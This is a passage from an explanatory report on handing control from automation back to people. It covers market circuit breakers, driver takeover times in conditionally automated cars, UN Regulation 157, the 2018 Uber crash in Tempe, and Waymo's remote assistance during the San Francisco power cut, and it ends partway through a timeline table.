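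In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that if the market fell another 2 percentage points, they would have to wait until the next day. The market fell through both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that Chinese index futures were more likely to fall when a halt was imminent.

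Other studies have found that traders hold back. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) used trading data from 2000 to 2011 and found that the closer a share's price came to its daily limit, the less likely it was to keep moving towards it, especially when falling. But trading can continue at the limit price, so sellers have less reason to hurry than before a complete halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that American traders also held back just before the halts of March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices had fallen faster as they approached the threshold on those days, but noted a New York Stock Exchange report that they mostly settled near it afterwards.

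The magnet effect is hard to separate from the bad news that brings a market close to a halt, and four American halts provide little evidence. The effect seems most plausible where the threshold is close and the halt is long, as in China's second stage. The Working Group rejected lowering the American trigger to 5 per cent because the industry had already had trouble with triggers that were too low.

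A needless halt stops prices from adjusting to news and prevents people from closing positions they no longer want. An investor who needs cash that morning may be unable to sell. Trading can also be harder after it resumes. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that after the 2020 halts, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, although trading volume rose and buyers returned to the worst-hit shares. Since October 2020, index futures have reopened 10 minutes into a 15-minute halt, giving investors some idea of prices before shares resume trading.

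## Automated cars that ask the driver to take over

Knight's staff could have disconnected their faulty program without understanding it, but a car on a motorway cannot just switch off its automation, because somebody has to steer. Instead, the car usually issues a takeover request that gives the driver a few seconds' notice. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments to find out how many seconds drivers need.

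SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts automated driving into levels. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3, conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film while the system is driving, but must take over quickly when prompted. A level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over within the conditions its makers designed it for.

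### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h while its driver reads a tablet. The car detects that the lane markings end about 250 metres ahead. At 36 metres a second, the car will get there in 7 seconds, which is the time budget. The car sounds a tone and shows a symbol on the dashboard.

The driver looks up at the road 0.9 seconds after the car asks her to take over, has her hands on the wheel after 1.8 seconds, and first deliberately steers or brakes after 2.9 seconds. These are typical averages from simulators when drivers get 7 seconds' warning. During her takeover time of 2.9 seconds, the car covers about 105 metres, leaving her 4.1 seconds before the markings run out.

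Drivers don't drive normally right after taking over from an automated car. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle their steering after taking control. A driver who has to change lanes or brake for a queue during that time will have less steady control than usual and only a partial idea of what is around her.

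Researchers differ on when a takeover ends, so they measure takeover time differently. Some stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others stop at the first input large enough to count as deliberate, commonly 2 degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the second definition, partly because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations.

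### Two more seconds of warning

The thresholds of 2 degrees and a tenth of the pedal's travel come from an experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), reported in *Take over!*. The researchers put 32 BMW employees, with an average age of 28, in a moving-base simulator travelling at 120 km/h and told them the automation was flawless and needed no watching. After about a quarter of an hour, while each driver was doing a visual task on a screen, the car ahead swerved aside to reveal an accident blocking the lane. The takeover request sounded at that moment, when half the drivers were 5 seconds from the accident and half were 7 seconds away. Another group met the same accident while driving by hand, with no alarm.

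With 5 seconds' warning, the drivers who braked did so after 2.1 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.3 seconds. With 7 seconds' warning, the averages were 3.1 and 3.7 seconds. Drivers given the longer warning first braked or steered about 0.8 seconds later, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

Drivers given 5 seconds' warning reacted faster than those given 7 seconds, but drove worse. Three people in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers in both groups braked or swerved hard, with average peak accelerations of 6.8 metres per second squared in the 5-second group and 5.7 in the 7-second group, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for those who had been driving by hand.

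The comparison with manual driving is the stronger result, because the difference in acceleration between the two warnings was not statistically significant. That analysis included only 28 drivers, after the researchers excluded four who had been looking at the road. Later experiments commonly gave drivers 7 seconds of warning, but this one did not show that 7 seconds was enough.

### Drivers who are in no hurry

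Most takeovers in everyday use would be routine, such as when a car is approaching its motorway exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a driving simulator that prompted them to take control when nothing was wrong, while they either watched the system or read a newspaper. Those who were reading took longer to respond, and their times varied more. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the simulated speed was 70 mph and response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

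A driver who takes 25.7 seconds to respond to a routine request might have taken five if she had seen an obstacle. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median delay was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver was doing. Response times measured without time pressure therefore reflect both how fast people can take over and how fast they think they need to.

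Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found the same pattern across 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, one for each set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows how the average changed when experimenters altered only one condition.

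| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| A task on a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds |
| A request with sound, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figure for sound comes from at most five studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers were more cautious and responded promptly even when they had time to spare.

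In a statistical model of all 520 averages, the effects multiply. A driver on an empty road who is looking at a mounted screen takes 2.15 seconds to answer an urgent request that comes with a sound. Holding the device raises this by 26 per cent and having other traffic to consider raises it by 20 per cent, so the estimate with both is about 3.25 seconds.

The effect of practice makes these results harder to apply, because most of the studies tested the same people several times, while an owner whose car rarely asks for help may get her first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. Zhang and colleagues suggested training drivers to take over, which might help if the training remained fresh.

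### Acting before understanding

A driver can turn the wheel deliberately without knowing whether the next lane is free. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, many drivers who changed lanes looked in the side mirror and used the indicator, but only a few checked the blind spot over their shoulder. The experimenters had left the middle lane empty. If a car had been in the blind spot, some successful takeovers would have ended in a collision.

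Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, distinguishes between a driver looking at the road, understanding what is happening, intending to step in and being able to control the car. These develop at different rates, and her first use of the controls shows at most that she intends to step in. Similarly, the pilot flying Air France 447 took the controls almost immediately, before he knew what had failed.

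A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Drivers respond fastest when the situation is most urgent, and several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues covered recorded quick responses with dangerously hard braking or steering. If a carmaker aimed only to shorten the average takeover time, it could do so by asking drivers to take over later and frightening them more.

Better measures are available, but they can conflict. A long minimum time to collision means that the car never came close to hitting anything, but Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable for them (and risky for whoever is behind). The researchers found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and no agreed standard for combining them.

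### Why the average misleads

Some drivers take much longer than the average, and hardly any can take much less, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. For example, if takeover times follow a lognormal curve with a median of 2.5 seconds and a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the mean is 2.8 seconds, close to the average across the 129 studies.

| Time since the request | Distance covered at 130 km/h | Drivers who have not yet acted |
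|---|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds | 102 metres | 40% |
| 5.7 seconds | 205 metres | 5% |
| 7 seconds | 253 metres | 2% |
| 8 seconds | 289 metres | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 361 metres | 0.3% |

If a designer set the time budget at the mean, two in five drivers would not yet have touched the controls when it ran out. About one in twenty drivers takes more than 5.7 seconds, and one in a hundred takes more than 8.

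A driver who acts within the 7-second budget may still be too late. Suppose a stationary lorry is 253 metres ahead when the request sounds, and the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. She needs about 82 metres to stop, so she has to start braking within 4.7 seconds. On the same curve, one driver in ten would start later than that and hit the lorry, although only one in fifty would take longer than 7 seconds.

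These percentages depend heavily on the assumed spread. If the spread were 0.7 instead of 0.5 and the median stayed the same, the share of drivers who had not acted after 10 seconds would rise from 0.3 to 2.4 per cent. The published data cannot show which value is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted the averages of different experiments better than a normal one, but the curve for individual drivers may have a different shape. They also noted that experimenters usually left out people who never responded, which removes the most dangerous cases from the average. Drivers in a 20-minute simulator session are also unlikely to be as deeply asleep as a commuter might be. Zhang and colleagues therefore declined to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

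Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 real takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over. Those drivers were testing prototypes on Californian roads and their job was to watch the automation, although test drivers do not always do so, as the 2018 crash in Tempe showed. Their times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a customer who is reading would take over.

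The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which describes Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, advised designers to consider the whole range of takeover times instead of the average. That range makes it hard to choose a single time budget, because one that suits the slowest drivers will be much longer than most people need.

### Can a warning come too early?

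Liang and colleagues describe the effect of the time budget as an inverted U. If the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, she cannot respond properly. The outcome improves as the budget grows, because she has time to look around, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out smoothly. Beyond some point, more time no longer makes the takeover safer, and the outcome slowly gets worse because the handover becomes inefficient and annoying. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may also treat the request as a false alarm and go back to what she was doing.

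There is good evidence about giving drivers too little time to take over, but little about giving them too much, and some of it concerns comfort. Of the 11 experiments that the review lists with a recommended time budget, only two tried more than 10 seconds. Wan and Wu (2018) tried up to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable because they found little further gain in safety beyond that. Wu and colleagues (2024) tried four budgets at 60 km/h and recommended the longest, 15 seconds. Another study, Yin and Pan (2020), found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The warning about false alarms comes from Huang and Pitts (2022), who tested only 4 and 7 seconds, so their experiment could hardly have shown what happens when a request comes half a minute early.

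Based on these results, the curve levels off, but it is uncertain whether it then falls. Liang and colleagues call the relationship qualitative and ask for experiments to measure it. A fall is plausible because an early request takes away some of the free time the customer bought the system for, and because people learn to ignore alarms that seem pointless.

Whether a takeover request comes too early also depends on the car's speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found that 7 seconds' warning was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

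### A time budget for each driver

If one fixed budget can't suit everyone, the car could choose one for the driver it has. Liang and colleagues propose that it should predict how long she will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives her time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. If the car predicts that she needs 3 seconds to take over and adds a buffer of 6, it asks her 9 seconds before it reaches its limit. If she actually needs 5 seconds, she has 4 left for the manoeuvre, but if she needs 8, she has only 1.

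To suggest a size for the buffer, the review subtracts the average takeover time from the recommended budget in each experiment that reported both. The buffer averages 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This average is weaker evidence than it looks because it partly reflects which budgets the researchers happened to test. In 8 of the 11 experiments, they recommended the longest budget they had tried or an even longer one. In an experiment that varied the buffer directly from 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the chosen limit.

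The prediction would use signals such as where the driver's hands are, where she is looking, the traffic, and how she has responded before. The review describes gaze as consistently validated and ready for use in cars, but its table of predictors lists gaze as "emerging". Cameras also have trouble in poor light or when something blocks their view of the driver's eyes.

Even a good predictor could fail in several ways:

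- The driver's state may change after the prediction. She may be watching the road when the car estimates 3 seconds, then reach for something on the back seat.
- Drivers take longer when they have longer, so a prediction based on urgent takeovers will be too low for relaxed ones, and the extra time may not all go into the buffer.
- The slowest drivers matter most and are the rarest in the data, especially if experimenters have left out those who never responded.
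- The car may not see far enough. At 130 km/h a 9-second budget requires it to recognize the problem 325 metres away, which is possible for a mapped motorway exit but much harder for debris on the road.

Feng adds that when a car talks to its driver, its prompts can produce the behaviour it then uses as evidence that she is ready. Suppose the car asks a driver to look ahead because of roadworks, and she glances up and says she is ready. She may have understood the scene, or she may just be doing what the car asked. A correct answer to a question such as which lane is open would be better evidence, but the conversation uses up time and attention that she needs for driving. Feng wants researchers to check estimates of readiness against separate tests of understanding and to count how often a car wrongly judges a driver ready.

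A wrong prediction also makes it harder to assign blame. If the time budget was too short, the driver can say that she had no fair chance. If it was long and she still crashed, the manufacturer can say that she was negligent, and she can reply that she had learned from months of early warnings not to hurry.

### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, so it does not rely on a prediction of how long the driver will need. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads, and it applies in countries including Japan and the members of the European Union. When it came into force in 2021, it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

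The sequence after a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, is as follows:

1. The car issues the request and goes on driving. It may slow down. Any film on its built-in screen stops.
2. Within 4 seconds, if the driver has not responded, the warning becomes more intense. It must include something she can feel, such as a vibration, unless the car is stationary.
3. If she has still not taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

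Before an expected event, such as the end of a motorway, the car must ask early enough to give the driver 10 seconds to respond and then, if necessary, brake to a stop. At a steady 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 while braking, so it must ask at least 524 metres before the motorway ends. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres. For an unexpected event, the car must ask as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself, and after a severe failure it may begin stopping without waiting 10 seconds.

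In the illustrative distribution, about one driver in 360 takes more than 10 seconds to respond. With no fallback, that driver's car would reach its limit with nobody in control. Under the regulation, the car slows to a stop. This is much better, but a stationary car in a motorway lane still endangers the traffic behind it.

As with the nuclear half-hour, designers may not count on the person for a fixed period, but she is free to act sooner. The rule also gives some protection against a driver taking over before she is ready. If she merely takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. A firm enough turn of the wheel still overrides the system. The check would catch a driver whose eyes are on her phone, but not one who is looking at the road without understanding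 what is happening.

The car also has to monitor the driver between requests. The driver must stay seated and belted, and at least every 30 seconds the system must detect signs that she is available, such as blinking or head movements. If it finds none, it warns her and must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds. This should catch most sleeping drivers before the car needs them, but it doesn't address handheld phone use, which added more than a second to takeover times in the experiments.

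### Whether to skip this level

Few conditionally automated cars have been offered for sale or lease. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. It later offered a version in California and Nevada, and raised the German limit to 95 km/h in 2025. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that works at up to 60 km/h.

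The European market then shrank. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it introduced in January 2026, after weak demand and high costs, and focused on a system the driver must supervise. According to press reports, BMW would drop its own system from the revised 7 Series. A European buyer in late 2026 will therefore probably find few, if any, new cars that allow the driver to look away. In China, the government approved two models, from Changan and BAIC, in December 2025, but only for fleet operators on particular roads in Chongqing and Beijing. General Motors and Ford have announced systems for 2028.

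Some firms decided years ago that the idea was unsound. In 2012 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways and told them to keep watching. Cameras in the cars recorded people using their phones, putting on make-up and falling asleep. Google, whose car project later became Waymo, gave up on cars that share the driving and worked on cars that need no driver. Ford said in 2017 that it would skip conditional automation, after its engineers had dozed off in test cars, and Volvo took a similar position. Ford's plan for 2028 reverses that decision. Britain's House of Lords Science and Technology Committee heard from human-factors researchers in 2017 and warned that the risks of conditional automation might be too great to tolerate.

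They argue, much as Bainbridge did about control rooms, that the better the automation, the less prepared the driver is for the difficult cases it hands over, and a few seconds' notice cannot make up for that.

However, the employees at Google and the engineers at Ford were supposed to be watching the road. Their lapses are evidence against supervised automation, which most carmakers now sell instead. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a test-track study by researchers including Volvo staff, provides more evidence. In the study, 21 of 76 drivers supervising a very reliable system crashed into an obstacle they were looking at, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They had apparently expected the car to deal with it. A supervised car may make a mistake without any warning, whereas a conditionally automated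 one has to detect its limits and alert the driver to take over.

The dispute therefore depends largely on what the car does if the driver doesn't take over in time. If it can always bring itself to a safe stop, the takeover request mainly saves the driver from being stranded, and a slow response is an inconvenience. But such a car is already close to level 4, and its maker might as well bring it up to that level. If the car can't always stop safely, a driver who is unusually slow to respond will eventually be the only protection against a crash.

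The case for conditional automation is strongest in traffic jams. Stopping from 60 km/h takes about 35 metres at the regulation's braking limit, the cars behind are also slow, and drivers have the most to gain from looking away. At 130 km/h, stopping in the lane is far more dangerous, so the system depends more on the driver taking over. Drivers could use the early German systems only in slow motorway traffic, which may be partly why so few people bought them.

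## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

A takeover request helps only if the car detects in time that it needs the driver. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber test car sounded its alert a fifth of a second before it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She died at the scene. According to CityLab (2019), it was the first recorded case of an autonomous vehicle killing a pedestrian.

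The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency, which she would usually have to notice for herself. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

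### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected Herzberg some 350 feet ahead. The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, each time discarding the positions that showed she was walking across the road.

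| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | It classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
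| 1.5 | It sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | It sees a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognizes an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Vasquez looked up before the alert sounded, so the alert could not have prompted her to. She then took about a second to turn the wheel, faster than the averages of two seconds or more in simulators, but the car travelled only another 35 centimetres before it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

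### Why the car waited

Uber's engineers called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system gave her no signal that the delay had begun.

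If the danger remained after that second, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms. Unfinished software detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes hard for each one endangers the traffic behind it. In the previous year and a half, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents during automated driving, and in 25 of them another driver had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not report how many of those 25 followed sudden braking. Needless braking also puts people off using a system. A Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said that his car had braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear road,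 and that he did not use the automation for about a month afterwards.

Uber also discouraged operators from acting early. It expected them to step in during an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something. They would have had trouble spotting such an error, since the tablet beside the wheel showed the route and the car's progress along it.

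The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

The F-16's ground-collision system also waits to avoid needless interventions, but it acts while it can still save the aircraft. Uber's system began its delay when there was hardly any time left to stop the car.

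### What the lost second cost

The speeds the NTSB published allow a rough calculation of how much difference the delay made, which the NTSB did not estimate. During the delay, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph because it was approaching a planned right turn. It covered about 19 metres in that time, going from about 22 metres from the point of impact to 3.5 metres.

| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
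|---|---|
| As happened | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Starts 1.2 seconds before, building up within Uber's limits | About 30 mph |
| Starts 1.2 seconds before, at 7 metres per second squared immediately | About 18 mph |
| Starts 1.2 seconds before, at the most the road allowed | Stops about 1.6 metres short |
| Starts 0.2 seconds before, at the most the road allowed | About 36 mph |

The last three rows are optimistic because real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Even so, braking at the start of that second could have made the impact much less severe, since at 18 mph the car would have had about a fifth of the energy it had at 39 mph. It would also have given Herzberg nearly half a second longer to get out of the way. Full braking at the end of the second would have reduced the car's speed by only about 3 mph.

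The software had already lost much more time by failing to recognize her. It detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but did not classify the situation as an emergency for the next 4.4 seconds. In a simulation Uber ran later, revised software identified her correctly and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

Volvo simulated its standard system with 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 cases and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or had slowed considerably when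 it hit.

### What the Board found about the operator

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

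The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That estimate may be too low. The investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact, but a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed. Full braking that began about 1.1 seconds before impact would therefore have been just enough to stop the car in time.

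An attentive operator might still have hesitated, because the car was already slowing for its turn and she could have taken this as a sign that it had detected the pedestrian.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the company's failure to guard against automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system because it seldom fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

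Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then introduced a tablet that made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

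Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Catching 18 operators with infrequent checks suggests that the problem was not confined to her.

### Drivers who look but do not act

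Vasquez would have had time to act if she had been watching the road, but people do not always use the time they have. Victor and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with a total of 106 drivers. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 per cent.

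Telling drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it did not prevent the crashes. The researchers concluded that a driver has to both watch the road and understand that she needs to act.

Drivers can quickly come to trust an automated car. In *Do you trust me?*, a hidden experimenter in the back seat simulated the automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. They were right not to, since the car was handling it, but a driver who has learned to rely on the car in such moments may also fail to intervene when it has not detected the hazard.

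These experiments show that the NTSB's 2 to 4 seconds is only the time an operator had, and is little guide to how likely she was to use it. They do not show that Vasquez would have failed if she had been watching, because people may react differently to a person crossing ahead than to a bag on a test track.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

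After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also gradually removed the one-second delay and let the system brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the delay. This result is encouraging, but the cars were travelling at little more than half their former top speed, so it doesn't show how often they would have braked needlessly at 45 mph. The chime is for operators who look away, as Vasquez did. It would not have helped the drivers in the test-track study who were already looking at the obstacle, but a second person in the car might have helped them.

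### Who took the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which according to ABC15 carries a prison sentence of at least a year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

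Green argues in *Death By Uber 3* that people who passively monitor a reliable system inevitably lose vigilance, and that the police judged Vasquez by data from drivers of ordinary cars. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job would be.

This argument is persuasive about the job, and the vigilance research Bainbridge cited supports it. But it excuses only part of what Vasquez did. She broke a rule she knew by playing a television show on her phone, which is different from letting her mind wander. Uber could have predicted that some operators would do this, and had already caught several.

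People tend to blame the driver of a partially automated car for a crash, whether or not she was paying attention. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people to read about a crash in which a car suddenly told its driver to take over and she failed to. Some read that she had been attentive, others that she had been using the car's entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants recognized that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer as a result. They also blamed a daydreaming driver about as much as one who had chosen to use the entertainment system. The crashes were fictional, so a jury that heard expert evidence might judge differently.

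### Supervised cars in 2025 and 2026

Far more people now do a version of Vasquez's job in their own cars, without her three weeks of training. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, about as long as Herzberg was. The files contain only crashes, so they cannot show how often drivers stepped in successfully.

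In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights. Among other things, it set out to examine whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. If a car stops at a red light and then sets off before the light changes, even an attentive driver may have only a second or two to stop it.

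When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it also put employees in the front passenger seats as safety monitors. It had to report crashes to NHTSA, but in its 2025 reports it withheld the crash descriptions as confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether a monitor had tried to intervene, or how late.

California required companies to report each year how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving. The NTSB noted the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the system slower to disengage, which would leave the operator less time to take over.

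## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, unlike Uber's test car, whose operator could have braked if she had been watching the road. When the robotaxi's software can't choose an action with enough confidence, the car sends a question to someone in an office, possibly on another continent. This system, called remote assistance, works as long as few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its staff could answer them.

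### Advising a car and driving one

When a Waymo car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out, its software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the software also asks a remote agent to confirm that the car can go. The car waits for the reply, then does the steering and braking itself. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents do not monitor cars between questions, and the software can reject their advice.

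In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a network connection, so a slow signal is much more dangerous. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which reports seven companies' answers to a Senate inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. At 30 mph, a car travels 4 metres in that time. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a response team in the United States can move a car remotely, and the car must already have stopped, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

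In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. These figures may be out of date, since Waymo had spread to 15 American cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

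Waymo says a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. A car may wait much longer than that for an agent to become free, and Waymo has said only that agents usually answer promptly. None of the seven companies would tell the senator's office how often their staff help, so outsiders can't calculate how close the staff are to being overloaded. If each question took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents could answer 140 a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to ask about once every 21 minutes.

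### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation cut off about a third of the city. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Mass Transit (2026), a trade magazine, carried a San Francisco Chronicle article on the texts that Mayor Daniel Lurie sent to Waymo's chief executive that evening. Together they give this sequence:

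| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals and mostly cope |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own premises are losing power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
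| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall of its cars |
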